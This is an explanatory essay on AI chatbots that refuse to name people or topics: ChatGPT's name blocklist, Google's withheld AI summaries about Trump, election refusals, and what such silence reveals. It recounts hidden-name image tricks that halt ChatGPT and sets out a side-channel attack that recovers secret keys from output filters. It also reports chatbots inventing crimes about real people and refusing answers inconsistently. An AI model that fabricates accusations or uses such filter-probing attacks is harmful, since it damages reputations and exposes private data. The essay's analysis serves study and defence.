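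## The names ChatGPT would not say

Google's notice appears under almost every name, so it doesn't single anyone out. In November 2024, users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, found a block that applied to only a handful of names. ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". Someone asked about this on Reddit on 26 November, and over the following week users found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

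Users saw a message such as "I'm unable to produce a response", and the conversation ended. The message didn't include a reason, so people had to guess what the six names had in common.

### A list of names outside the model

The cause was an output filter with a fixed list of names, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). ChatGPT displays a reply piece by piece as the model produces it. A filter that checks the growing text can't react until the model has written all or nearly all of a listed name, so the user sees an ordinary reply begin and then stop, sometimes mid-sentence.

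Several test results fit this explanation. The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software, so the models could write the names and the block must have been part of the ChatGPT application. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that ChatGPT also failed when a user asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left, although the prompt contained the name only in reverse. ZME Science found that ChatGPT would talk about "David de Rothschild" but crashed at the exact words "David Mayer", so the filter was matching letters rather than recognising a person.

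404 Media also got the error whenever its prompt contained one of the names it tried. The software may have checked prompts too, or the model may have repeated the name in its reply.

A filter like this appeals to a company because it works every time, and OpenAI had no dependable way to stop its models from inventing things. *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 was 70–80% accurate on average, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored about 19 percentage points lower. The test questions covered subjects such as history and business, not individual people.

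But the filter checked only the name, so it blocked the true statement "Brian Hood exposed a bribery scandal" along with the false one "Brian Hood went to prison for bribery". It also protected Hood only within ChatGPT, because an application another company built on the API could still produce the false statement.

OpenAI had not published the list, so nobody could have predicted from public facts which names ChatGPT would refuse to say. What the refusals revealed about the people on the list depends on how their names got there.

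### What is on record about each name

Hood, an Australian mayor, has the clearest history. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. Ars Technica reports that the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* reports that, about a month after Hood's threat, a reader of the blog pointed out that ChatGPT broke on his name.

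Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, wrote in April 2023 that ChatGPT had reported a claim of sexual harassment against him that nobody had made. The harassment supposedly took place on a trip that never happened, while he was on a faculty where he had never taught, and ChatGPT cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Turley told 404 Media that he had not sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him.

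| Name | On record | Guesswork |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Threatened to sue, and OpenAI agreed to filter the false statements | OpenAI did this by blocking his name |
| Jonathan Turley | Complained publicly about an invented accusation | The complaint led to the block |
| Guido Scorza | An Italian data protection expert who posted advice on using European law to make ChatGPT delete personal data | OpenAI blocked his name in response to his own request |
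| Jonathan Zittrain | A Harvard law professor who had not threatened to sue or asked for a block | His article about controlling AI agents, or his appearance in a lawsuit, led to the block |
| David Faber | Nothing, though people assumed he was the CNBC journalist | He made a removal request under European law |
| David Mayer | OpenAI called the block a mistake | A Rothschild, a historian or somebody unknown asked for it |

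The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI does not explain why ChatGPT would not say Zittrain's name. The suit cites work by both Zittrain and Turley, but when 404 Media tried the names of other writers cited in it, ChatGPT had no trouble with them. Suing OpenAI did not automatically get a person's name blocked either. Mark Walters sued the company for defamation in 2023, and Ars Technica found that ChatGPT would write his name.

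Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, disputed Benj Edwards's claim in Ars Technica to know why ChatGPT would not say the names. Edwards replied in the comments that the names were on a filter that began with the Hood settlement and existed to prevent false statements about people. He added that OpenAI reads his articles and had not disputed this one. OpenAI's silence is weak support, since it had not answered his questions about the names either. Edwards has good evidence for how the block worked and a plausible account of how it started, but Masnick was right that the reasons for blocking most of the names were speculation.

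The block revealed little about Hood and Turley, who had both complained in public. It was less fair to Zittrain, because anyone who knew about the other two could reasonably have suspected that ChatGPT had also said something damaging about him and that he had threatened OpenAI over it. He was in much the same position as the people in the worked example who had no criminal record but whom the assistant refused to discuss.

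### Guessing which David Mayer

Hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, are called David Mayer. Suppose there are 1,000, and that OpenAI had blocked the name because one of them asked. Without other information, the chance that any particular David Mayer made the request is 0.1%. The error message would have been the same whichever of them had asked, so it couldn't help anyone identify him.

404 Media counted five threads about the name David Mayer on Reddit's conspiracy forum, where many users decided it referred to David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family that has long been a target of antisemitic conspiracy theories. But from the start, ChatGPT would write "David de Rothschild", which a filter meant to hide him would presumably have blocked too. He told the Guardian that he had not asked for his name to be removed and had never had any contact with ChatGPT, adding, "Sadly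 it all is being driven by conspiracy theories."

His denial could only partly dispel this insinuation, because people who believed that a powerful man had erased himself from ChatGPT would expect him to deny it.

Another candidate was David Mayer, an American theatre historian living in Britain. Techdirt reports that terrorist watch lists had confused him with a Chechen member of Islamic State who sometimes used the same name. That gave him a known reason to object to how computers handled his name, but nobody produced evidence that he had complained to OpenAI. If he had, blocking every David Mayer would have repeated the watch lists' mistake of treating a shared name as belonging to one person.

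The error appeared in ChatGPT but not in the API, which suggests that the model itself was not at fault. Some people suspected an accident, and one suggestion in *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, was a "glitch token", a fragment of text that makes a model behave strangely.

### What OpenAI's answer gave away

On 3 December OpenAI told the Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name and prevented it from appearing in responses". ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again by then. The Guardian also reported that OpenAI declined to comment on whether the glitch was related to a right-to-be-forgotten procedure.

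OpenAI confirmed that it had a tool for flagging and hiding names, but would neither confirm nor deny that a removal request was involved. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, took the two replies together as confirmation that there had been a request. This relies on the unstated assumption that a company with no request to hide would have said so. Branwen compared it to people from OpenAI refusing to confirm or deny that they had signed agreements forbidding them to discuss whether they had signed. Their silence was evidence that the agreements existed, and this was later confirmed.

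How much OpenAI's silence revealed depends on how often it would have declined to comment if there had been no request. Suppose a reader thought a request was 50% likely, and that OpenAI would certainly decline to comment if there had been one. If, without a request, it would have declined one time in five and said "no" the other four, its silence raises the probability of a request to 83%. If it would have declined nine times in ten, the probability rises only to about 53%.

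The second assumption seems closer to the truth. OpenAI had not responded to Ars Technica or 404 Media either, so it usually said little about the names. It also had a good reason to decline, the same one an agency has for giving a Glomar response even when it holds no records. People rarely have such a reason to keep quiet about whether they have signed a contract, so Branwen's comparison is weaker than it looks. The press officer may also not have known the answer, or the tool may have handled defamation complaints as well as removal requests, in which case a simple "no" might have misled people.

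Neowin's *OpenAI finally reveals why ChatGPT won't say "David Mayer"* reported that OpenAI had ruled out European privacy law and personal requests as the cause. But the word "mistakenly" in the quoted statement leaves both possible, because the mistake could have happened while OpenAI was handling a real request, for example if somebody with a longer name had asked and the tool shortened the name. Branwen and Neowin drew opposite conclusions from the same partial answer, and the evidence supports neither strongly.

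Branwen was right, though, that answering in part is risky. OpenAI called one of six blocks a mistake and fixed it, and the admission may have been riskier than the fix. Anyone who found the other five names still failed had reason to think OpenAI had blocked them on purpose. The National Security Agency's example of Persons A, B and C involved the same problem.

As with Google's notice, the risk was greater for people with rare names, such as Guido Scorza, than for any one David Mayer.

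### The cost to everyone else

The filter applied to everyone with a listed name, including people who had never heard of OpenAI. In Ars Technica's example, a teacher asks ChatGPT to sort a class list, and it fails because one pupil is called David Mayer. A David Faber who wanted help with a job application would have had the same problem whenever the draft included his name.

The block also had disadvantages for the people on the list. A student couldn't use ChatGPT to summarise an article by Zittrain if the summary named him. Hood had wanted ChatGPT to stop calling him a criminal, but the block also prevented it from saying that he was the whistleblower.

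Anyone who knew a listed name could also use it to stop ChatGPT from working. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in a picture of a maths problem, in barely visible letters. ChatGPT read the picture and stopped, and a user who hadn't spotted the name would not have known why. A name hidden in a contract or a CV would have had the same effect. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner could keep ChatGPT from processing a page by adding a listed name to it, and that ChatGPT would probably be unable to answer questions about Ars Technica's own article.

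Masnick thought blocking names might be the cheapest way for AI companies to avoid nuisance legal threats, but it could not last because the list grows with every person who complains loudly enough. In his view, the person who publishes a chatbot's false statement without checking it should be liable for the harm, not the AI company. That would hold a careless newspaper responsible, but it would do much less for someone whose neighbour asks a chatbot about them in private and believes the reply.

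### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. He has never been accused of a crime. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the Austrian privacy group filed for him with Norway's data protection authority that March, notes that the reply also gave his correct home town and number of sons, and nearly the right age gap between the boys.

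The Decoder could not reproduce the story in ChatGPT or four other chatbots. noyb said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations was off and that the answer had also appeared in other accounts, but it had not shared evidence of this. The Decoder noted that without the full conversation, nobody can tell whether Holmen's earlier messages influenced the reply.

Under the GDPR, a company must take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate and to erase or correct what is wrong. When Holmen complained to OpenAI, he got a standard reply. noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and retrain the model until it gave accurate results about him. It also suggested a fine.

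Blocking Holmen's name would not satisfy noyb. In an earlier case about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the data, only block it on certain prompts. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that blocked false information remains in the system, and that the GDPR covers data a company keeps internally as much as data it shows to users. A block could also keep Holmen's neighbours from reading that he was a murderer, but leave them wondering why ChatGPT refused to write his name.

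OpenAI's account suggests that its models' errors are difficult to correct. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), about a Dutch user's complaint, reports the company's explanation that its training data is not indexed by person. Training spreads the influence of any one item across billions of numbers, and OpenAI says it cannot undo the training. The false story about Holmen may never have been in the training data, and the model may have made it up.

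Lawyers therefore disagree about whether the GDPR's accuracy rule applies. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, written in October 2026, Jansen and Per Meyerdierks raise the prior question of whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data. They say it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The story about Holmen looked factual because it included a real town and a court sentence.

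noyb's practical point doesn't depend on finding a false sentence stored somewhere. A model that has invented a murder once may do it again, and a filter on one application leaves that tendency in place for everyone who uses the model elsewhere. Making the model accurate about Holmen wouldn't require teaching it more about his life, either. For someone with no public role, "I have no information about this person" is usually accurate, and an abstention that most people would get doesn't make anyone look suspicious.

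The Irish regulator took over the case in June 2025, although noyb had argued that OpenAI's Dublin office did not make the real decisions about ChatGPT. In November 2026 noyb still listed the complaint as pending.

### Complaints about AI answers in 2026

Published tests of the other five names since 2024 are hard to find, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT still refuses to say any of them. OpenAI still uses blocklists. When someone asks the company to delete their data, it adds verified personal information to a list that keeps it out of replies, according to PPC Land's *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules broken from the start* (2026). OpenAI also filters the same information out of future training.

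These lists do less damage if they block something only one person has, such as an email address, because blocking a name affects everyone who shares it. In the Dutch case, OpenAI searched its training data for the complainant's verified email address and found no copies. But blocking an email address doesn't stop ChatGPT from inventing an accusation against someone, and that accusation can harm them even if it includes only their name.

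OpenAI also told the Canadian regulators that it had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to withhold private details such as home addresses, even if the person was famous or the details were already online. This is closer to a consistent refusal policy, because the decision depends on the kind of information and not on who has complained. OpenAI reported that the training worked 98% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-4, but gave the regulators no evidence to support this. It had no measurements for rumours or opinions about people. A rule about addresses would not have stopped the stories about Hood, Turley or Holmen.

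OpenAI's main remedy for false stories is now to have ChatGPT search the web before it answers a question about a person. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepted that this reduces the risk of inaccurate answers, and noyb says that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after OpenAI introduced web search. Unlike the name filter, web search helps people who have never complained, and it allows ChatGPT to give true answers about those who have.

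Other companies' AI systems still draw complaints even when they search the web. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a court ordered Google to defend a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false AI statements. In September another judge let part of a suit by James Keene go ahead. Keene, an author who says he once worked undercover for the FBI, alleges that the AI summaries above Google's search results described him as a convict serving a life sentence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene says the false claims continued until at least late September, long after he had told Google about them. If his allegations are true, a filter on his name could have stopped the claims on the day he complained, but it would also have blocked summaries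 about everyone else named James Keene.

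## AI answers withheld for one politician and given for another

In autumn 2025, people who asked Google whether Donald Trump had signs of dementia got no AI summary, while people who asked the same question about Joe Biden could get one. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's 'Dementia' Cover-Up* reported that the difference had led to accusations of bias, censorship and a possible cover-up.

### What each outlet found

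Google shows an *AI Overview* above the ordinary results of some searches, and has a separate tab, *AI Mode*, that normally answers in prose. The Verge, a technology site, was the first to report that Google treated two politicians differently, and *Google AI blocks Trump dementia query summaries* (Gülen, 2025) describes the comparisons in detail. A search for "does trump show signs of dementia" brought up the notice "An AI Overview is not available for this search." In AI Mode, the same question returned ten links and no prose.

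The question about Biden also produced no AI Overview, but AI Mode wrote a summary that began with a warning that public information alone could not settle the matter. The question about Barack Obama produced a summary in both AI Overview and AI Mode.

Other outlets then ran their own searches, including the Independent, a British newspaper, in Lubin's *Google AI Overview appears to block results on searches*. The Daily Beast's *Google Accused of Blocking Searches About Trump, 79, and Dementia* and MobileSyrup's *Google potentially hiding AI Overview searches about Trump’s mental state* also reported tests. So did *Google appears to be throttling AI searches*, which the blog Media Nation published two days after The Verge's story.

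| Test | Question | AI Overview | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Verge, as told by Gülen | Does he show signs of dementia? | None for either man, with a notice for Trump | Links for Trump, summary for Biden |
| Lubin | Is he in cognitive decline? | Notice for Trump, summary for Biden | Links for Trump, summary for Biden |
| The Daily Beast | Does he show signs of dementia? | Notice for Trump had gone | Links for Trump, summary for Biden |
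| Media Nation | Is he showing signs of dementia? | None for either man | Links for Trump, summary for Biden |
| MobileSyrup | Various, about either man's mental acuity | None for either man | Links for Trump, summary for Biden |

The AI Mode results all agree, but the AI Overview results don't. Only Lubin found that the same wording produced an Overview for Biden but not for Trump. When she tried The Verge's wording, the notice no longer appeared.

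If Google shows an AI Overview for a search about one politician but not for a similar search about another, that is weak evidence of special treatment, because Google leaves Overviews out so often. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 popular American searches that spring. An Overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches, 7.5% of political ones and 55.5% of questions beginning with "is". If two "is" questions each had an independent 55.5% chance of an Overview, exactly one of them would get it about half the time (2 × 0.555 × 0.445 ≈ 0.49). These figures are only a rough guide to 2025, because half the searches were about sport and Google may have changed its rules in the meantime.

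Chance is a poor explanation for these results. If AI Mode had left out the summary for one of the two men at random in each test, the probability of leaving out Trump's all five times would have been one in 32. Something about the question made AI Mode treat Trump differently, but that doesn't necessarily mean his name was on a list.

Google told the Independent that its systems decide automatically where an AI response would be useful and are "not always 100 percent consistent". It added that for some topics, such as current events, AI Mode may show a list of links. The statement did not mention Trump or dementia.

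### What the missing summary could mean

The missing summary is not evidence about Trump's health or Biden's. The personnel assistant could read the file on the colleague it refused to discuss, but Google's software was summarising web pages, and nothing suggests that it had either man's medical records. The summary was therefore as likely to be missing if Trump was well as if he was ill. The software might have reacted to the amount of news coverage, which could be connected to his health, but the missing summary adds nothing to what anyone can learn by reading that coverage.

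The gap is compatible with several explanations:

- Google may treat questions about a serving president as current events. Biden and Obama had both left office, so this would account for every AI Mode result without any favour to Trump.
- Google may have wanted to avoid a false statement about someone's health. According to AARP's *Can I Trust Google’s AI Search Results?*, the company had already promised to keep AI Overviews off "hard news topics".
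- Google may have feared Trump's reaction. The Verge raised this possibility, along with the worry about accuracy, in a passage that Media Nation quotes. In the same week YouTube, which Google owns, agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over the suspension of his account.
- The software may have written a summary and then hidden it. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), a study of 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care, found that the code of some results pages contained an Overview that the user couldn't see.
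- Someone at Google may have blocked the combination of Trump's name and words such as "dementia", for any of these reasons.

Legal risk is another possible motive, but the best-known ruling came too late to have caused the difference in treatment. eWeek's *Google AI and the End of Search as We Know It* reports that in June 2026 a Munich court issued a preliminary decision holding Google responsible for allegedly defamatory statements in AI Overviews.

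A search about another serving head of government would have helped to separate these explanations. If AI Mode had returned only links for that person too, the current-events rule would have looked likely. A summary would have suggested that Google was being careful about Trump in particular. Testing became harder once the story was out, because the subject was then breaking news. A reader of Media Nation pointed out that a search for "Trump dementia" now mostly found articles about Google limiting such searches.

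Suspicion of Google is more reasonable than suspicion about Trump's health. A company afraid of the president would be more likely to withhold the summary, so the difference in treatment raises the probability that Google was afraid, but only slightly, because a current-events rule would have produced the same results.

### Modi, Meta and the 2020 election

Google faced a similar complaint in February 2024. The Guardian reported that a user asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, was a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused him of policies that some experts considered fascist. When the user asked about Trump, it replied that elections were a complex topic and suggested a Google search. It also gave no clear answer about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. India was about to hold an election too, so caution about elections doesn't explain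 why Gemini answered the question about Modi.

In this case, the politician with a grievance was the one Gemini had answered a question about. An Indian technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, accused Google of breaking Indian law. Google replied that Gemini was not always reliable on political topics, and in March it announced restrictions on what Gemini would answer about elections. The restrictions made Gemini treat politicians more equally by withholding more answers, including harmless ones. For example, WIRED found in June 2024 that Gemini would not say who had won the 2020 American presidential election.

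People sometimes see a chatbot's refusal to discuss a politician as an attack on that politician rather than protection. After a gunman shot at Trump in July 2024, Meta programmed its chatbot to give a generic reply to questions about the attack. Cercone and Swann (2024), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describe how users contrasted this with a long answer about Kamala Harris's campaign and accused Meta of helping her. Meta said early reports of the shooting were contradictory and it had not wanted to repeat errors. Trump's supporters took the refusal as an attack on him, although his critics saw Google's refusal in 2025 as a favour to him. Their inferences probably depended more on their opinion of the company than on the refusal.

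In October 2026, AI Mode also declined to name the winner of the 2020 election. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that AI Mode named Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024 but referred users to official results for 2020. Katz tested the Gemini app on the same day and reports in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (2026) that it named Biden. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather wrote that Google had "specifically prevented" AI Mode from answering.

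Google blamed a "technical gap". Its systems check answers about recent elections against news reports or Associated Press results, and answers about older elections against historical records. Google said the gap affected the 2020 election and the 2022 Senate races.

Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, compared AI Mode's answers across candidates and elections, which nobody reported doing in 2025. AI Mode declined to say whether Biden had won in 2020 or whether Trump had, but it answered both "did Trump win" and "did Clinton win" for 2016. The refusal therefore depended on the year, not the politician, which supports Google's account. However, Molloy notes that journalists who connected through other countries, including Canada and France, got a direct answer, and that Google did not explain why. By that evening, AI Mode was again naming Biden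 as the winner.

One user's screenshot can mislead because another user may get a different reply. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the US government's chatbot answered some people's questions about the 2020 election and refused to answer other people's.

### How often Google gives no summary

Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student in Australia, collected more than 17,000 results for searches about politics and news between April and June 2025, a few months before the dispute over Trump. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) says nearly half of the searches produced an AI Overview. The "not available" notice appeared most often for political figures and sensitive political topics. So Google didn't create the notice for questions about Trump's mental health, but this doesn't show that it treated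 all politicians alike.

Weinbrand criticised the notice because users can't tell from it whether there was too little reliable information, a technical fault occurred or Google decided to withhold the summary. Each explanation would justify a different conclusion. The missing summary would be an abstention in the first case and a refusal in the last.

Xu and colleagues' figure for politics is much lower than Weinbrand's, probably because most of their searches were short popular phrases. They also found that Google is less cautious about health than about politics, showing Overviews on 26.6% of health searches. A question about a president's dementia is about both, so Google's response can't be predicted from either figure. Google does not publish its criteria. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems, looked at Google's AI results before three German state elections in September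 2026 and found them opaque and hard to make sense of, according to *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen* (Reuter, 2026).

### The argument that silence means bad news

An argument from economics seems to support the people who were suspicious. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981, and economists call the process it describes *unravelling*.

Suppose sellers offer goods of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally common. Each seller knows the quality and can prove it for free or keep quiet, but can't lie. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect the average quality, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by proving it. Once they do, the average among silent sellers falls to 2, and sellers with a 3 gain by speaking too. The average then falls to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 also speak. In the end only sellers with a 1 are silent, and buyers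 can correctly infer that a silent seller has a 1.

A seller of quality $q$ will keep quiet only if buyers expect at least that much from a silent seller:

$$q \le E[\text{quality} \mid \text{silence}].$$

The right-hand side is the average quality of the silent sellers. If their quality varied, the best of them would be above that average and would speak up, so only sellers of equal quality can all stay silent. They must have the lowest quality, because otherwise a seller below them could stay silent and pass for one of them.

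The same reasoning could apply to politicians. If voters knew that every candidate had taken a memory test and could publish the score, they would have good reason to worry about a candidate who didn't publish it. But the argument is about people who withhold their own scores, which Google was not doing.

| Assumption | Seller, or candidate with a test score | Google and a question about Trump |
|---|---|---|
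| The silent party knows the fact | Yes | No, it has only what is on the web |
| It can prove the fact | Yes, by publishing the result | No, a summary of news reports proves nothing about someone's health |
| It gains if people believe the best | Yes | Perhaps a little, if it wants to please him |
| It has no other reason to keep quiet | Yes, disclosure is free | No, a wrong answer could bring complaints or a lawsuit |

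The first failure alone breaks the argument. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops partway if some people have nothing to disclose, because observers can't tell them from people with something to hide. Suppose half the sellers have never had their goods tested. Sellers who know their goods rate a 1 or a 2 can then stay silent too, and the average quality of the silent sellers' goods is about 2.6 instead of 1. If none of the silent sellers knows the quality of their goods, the average is 3, which is what buyers expected at the start. Google's silence about Trump's health is a case of this last kind.

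A supporter of the suspicious reading might reply that Google knew what a summary would contain, even if it didn't know whether Trump was ill. If Google wanted to please him, it would have withheld summaries only of unflattering coverage. That may be so, but AI Mode listed ten links on the subject, so users could see for themselves how unflattering the coverage was.

The argument works better against Google itself. Google knows why AI Mode withheld the summary, and presumably wants people to believe the reason was innocent. If it could easily show that a current-events rule was the cause, its failure to do so counts against it. But companies also keep their rules vague to stop people from exploiting them, so Google's vague statement in 2025, like OpenAI's refusal to comment on David Mayer, justifies only slightly more suspicion.

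### How people judge silence

In *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (2016), Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton report seven experiments on how people react to someone who declines to answer. In one, participants compared two possible dates who had filled in a questionnaire about bad behaviour, such as not telling a partner about a sexually transmitted disease. The possible answers ranged from "never" to "frequently", with the option to "choose not to answer". Participants preferred someone who admitted to doing such things frequently over someone who had declined to answer.

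Participants showed the same preference in hiring decisions that involved questions about drug use and poor grades. People even thought less of someone who declined to answer a question about giving blood, though the answer might have reflected well on that person. But when participants imagined having something unpleasant to reveal, many chose to hide it, apparently without expecting the harm this would do.

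Unravelling can't fully explain these results. "Frequently" was the worst answer on the form, so the person who declined to answer could not have been hiding anything worse. A participant who cared only about the behaviour should have liked that person at least as much as the one who answered "frequently". John and colleagues attribute the difference to trust, since participants considered people who hid things less trustworthy. Participants judged the person harshly when he or she had chosen to hide the information.

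Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). They tested the unravelling argument with a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or leave the report blank. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed high. Players repeated the game many times.

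Senders reported high numbers but often left low ones blank, including some above 1. If unravelling were complete, they would have reported every number from 2 to 5, and receivers would have read a blank as a 1. Instead, receivers who saw a blank guessed too high on average. Senders predicted those guesses accurately, so they knew that hiding a low number would benefit them. Receivers became more sceptical only when the researchers repeatedly showed them the true numbers after their guesses.

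The two findings are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Jin and colleagues measured receivers' guesses about a fact, and a receiver can be suspicious of a blank but still guess too high. If senders always hid 1 and 2 and reported everything else, the hidden numbers would average 1.5. A receiver who guessed 2 would be below the overall average of 3 but still too high. John and colleagues measured whether people liked and trusted someone, and a person can dislike being refused an answer without working out what the answer probably was.

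The setting also affects whether people notice a refusal. John and colleagues' questionnaire showed the refusal beside another person's confession, but in ordinary life people often overlook missing information. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found in 2012 that, after allowing for other differences between films, American films earned more at the box office if distributors had withheld them from critics before release. Many filmgoers evidently did not notice the lack of reviews or did not ask why there were none.

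Someone who searches for Trump's name and gets ordinary links may not think about the missing summary. A notice that a summary is "not available" draws attention to the gap, and a screenshot of the answer about Biden draws more. John and colleagues' results suggest that people will then blame whoever they think chose to withhold the answer. If they think Google chose to, the politician should escape blame. But if they believe the politician arranged it, they may judge him as harshly as if he had declined to answer himself. Some people believed this of a Rothschild when ChatGPT would not write "David Mayer".

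### Experiments with AI refusals

Researchers have also begun to test how people react when a chatbot refuses. Joel Wester and colleagues compared four styles of refusal in *"As an AI language model, I cannot"* (2024). Participants found brief, unexplained refusals the most frustrating and least useful, and generally preferred refusals that steered them towards something else. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Mingqian Zheng and colleagues had 480 participants judge replies to a range of requests. Replies that gave general information but left out the risky details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals.

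Both studies measured what people thought of the reply or the chatbot, not what they concluded about a third person named in the question. A politer refusal might leave that conclusion unchanged. Most of the evidence that users draw such conclusions about politicians comes from headlines and social media posts, which overrepresent people with strong opinions.

A simple experiment could test whether answering for one senator and refusing for another makes people suspect illness. One group would see only a refusal to discuss a fictional senator's health. A second would see the same refusal beside an answer about another senator. A third would see both, plus a statement that the system never discusses the health of anyone in office, and a fourth would see nothing about either senator's health. Each group would then estimate the chance that the first senator was ill. If the second group's estimate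 was higher than the first's, the comparison would be raising suspicion. If the third group's estimate matched the fourth's, stating the rule would have removed the suspicion.

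## Finding out from blocked outputs whose data a system holds

Google's software had no private information about Trump's health, but other AI systems hold private data, and some of their safeguards use that data to determine what to block. An outsider can then learn about the data by observing what the safeguards block. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) calls such a leak a *privacy side channel*. It comes from the parts of a system around the model, such as its filters, and can reveal far more than the model would alone.

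### Filters that stop a model from repeating its training data

Language models memorise some passages of their training data and can reproduce them word for word. A developer can prevent this with an output filter that compares the model's text with the training data and blocks any match over a certain length.

Suppose a clinic trains an assistant on its patients' letters and adds such a filter. A user asks the assistant to repeat the sentence "Nora Ellis began treatment for alcohol dependence in April". The assistant repeats it, and also repeats a version with "May", but it can't produce the version with "June". The user, who was only guessing, can conclude that the June sentence is in one of the letters.

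If the filter blocks every passage that matches the training data, any passage the model writes is certainly not in that data. A missing passage is harder to interpret, because the model might not have written it even without the filter. Debenedetti and colleagues removed most of this doubt by comparing the output with the filter on and off, or by using prompts that nearly any capable model would continue with the passage.

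The researchers tested the idea on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with a filter of this kind. With the filter on, Copilot could reproduce all the code they tried that was added to a popular public project after October 2021, but could not reproduce much of the earlier code. They inferred that the training data was collected around then. The code was public, so the test exposed nobody, but it showed that the method worked on a commercial product whose filter they had never seen.

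In their next experiment, the researchers showed that a filter can expose secrets the model never memorised. They simulated a filter for GPT-Neo, a family of openly available models, and added to its list 1,000 secret cryptographic keys that the models had not trained on. Knowing only the standard first line of every key file, they recovered about 90% of the keys from what the filter blocked. This took roughly 340,000 queries on average, which an operator might notice.

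The filter has the same flaw as a database auditor that checks the true answer before refusing a question. *Differential privacy*, a method of training with random noise so that no single example has much influence on the model, doesn't fix this flaw because the filter still compares the output with the original data, and one matching letter is enough to trigger the filter.

Membership inference on large language models is weak without a filter. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, so they could check every guess. Many earlier tests had compared training text from before 2017 with other text from after 2023, so a method could do well by recognising when a text was written. Shi and colleagues instead matched the training and non-training text on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality.

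They measured success by *AUC*, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random passage from the training data than to a random one from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method 1. The best methods averaged only 0.68. Results improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters, but no further at 32 billion. The methods also need the probabilities a model assigns to words, which a chatbot's users often can't see. Debenedetti and colleagues' method needed only text. In the GPT-Neo experiment, it judged with over 99.9% accuracy whether a possible next fragment was in the filter's data.

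GitHub later let Copilot users choose to see matching code with a link to its source, instead of having the filter block it. Copilot finds these matches in an index of public repositories, so a match shows that the code is public, which anyone could have checked. Blocking on this basis would therefore be a consistent refusal policy. But an index of public text can't stop a model from repeating a private letter. The clinic would do better to remove patients' names before training, though its assistant then couldn't answer a doctor's questions about a particular patient.

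Filters on users' requests can reveal what other users have submitted. People who try to fool an image classifier often send it many slightly altered copies of one picture, so researchers have proposed rejecting any image that closely resembles a recent one, whoever sent it. Debenedetti and colleagues simulated this defence with 1,000 images that users had already submitted and 1,000 that they had not. From the rejections, they could correctly tell which group each of the 2,000 images belonged to. Someone with a copy of a private photo could use such a filter to find out whether anyone had uploaded it. The operator could prevent this by comparing each image only with the same user's earlier ones, but someone trying to fool the classifier could then avoid detection by opening several accounts.

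### Assistants that search a document store

Many organisations let an assistant search their documents and write its answer from what it finds. This is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. If nothing in the store matches the question, a well-designed assistant says "I don't know". That is honest, but it means an informative answer is evidence that the store holds a matching document. If a user asks a clinic's assistant when Nora Ellis has her next appointment and gets a date, the user can infer that she is a patient.

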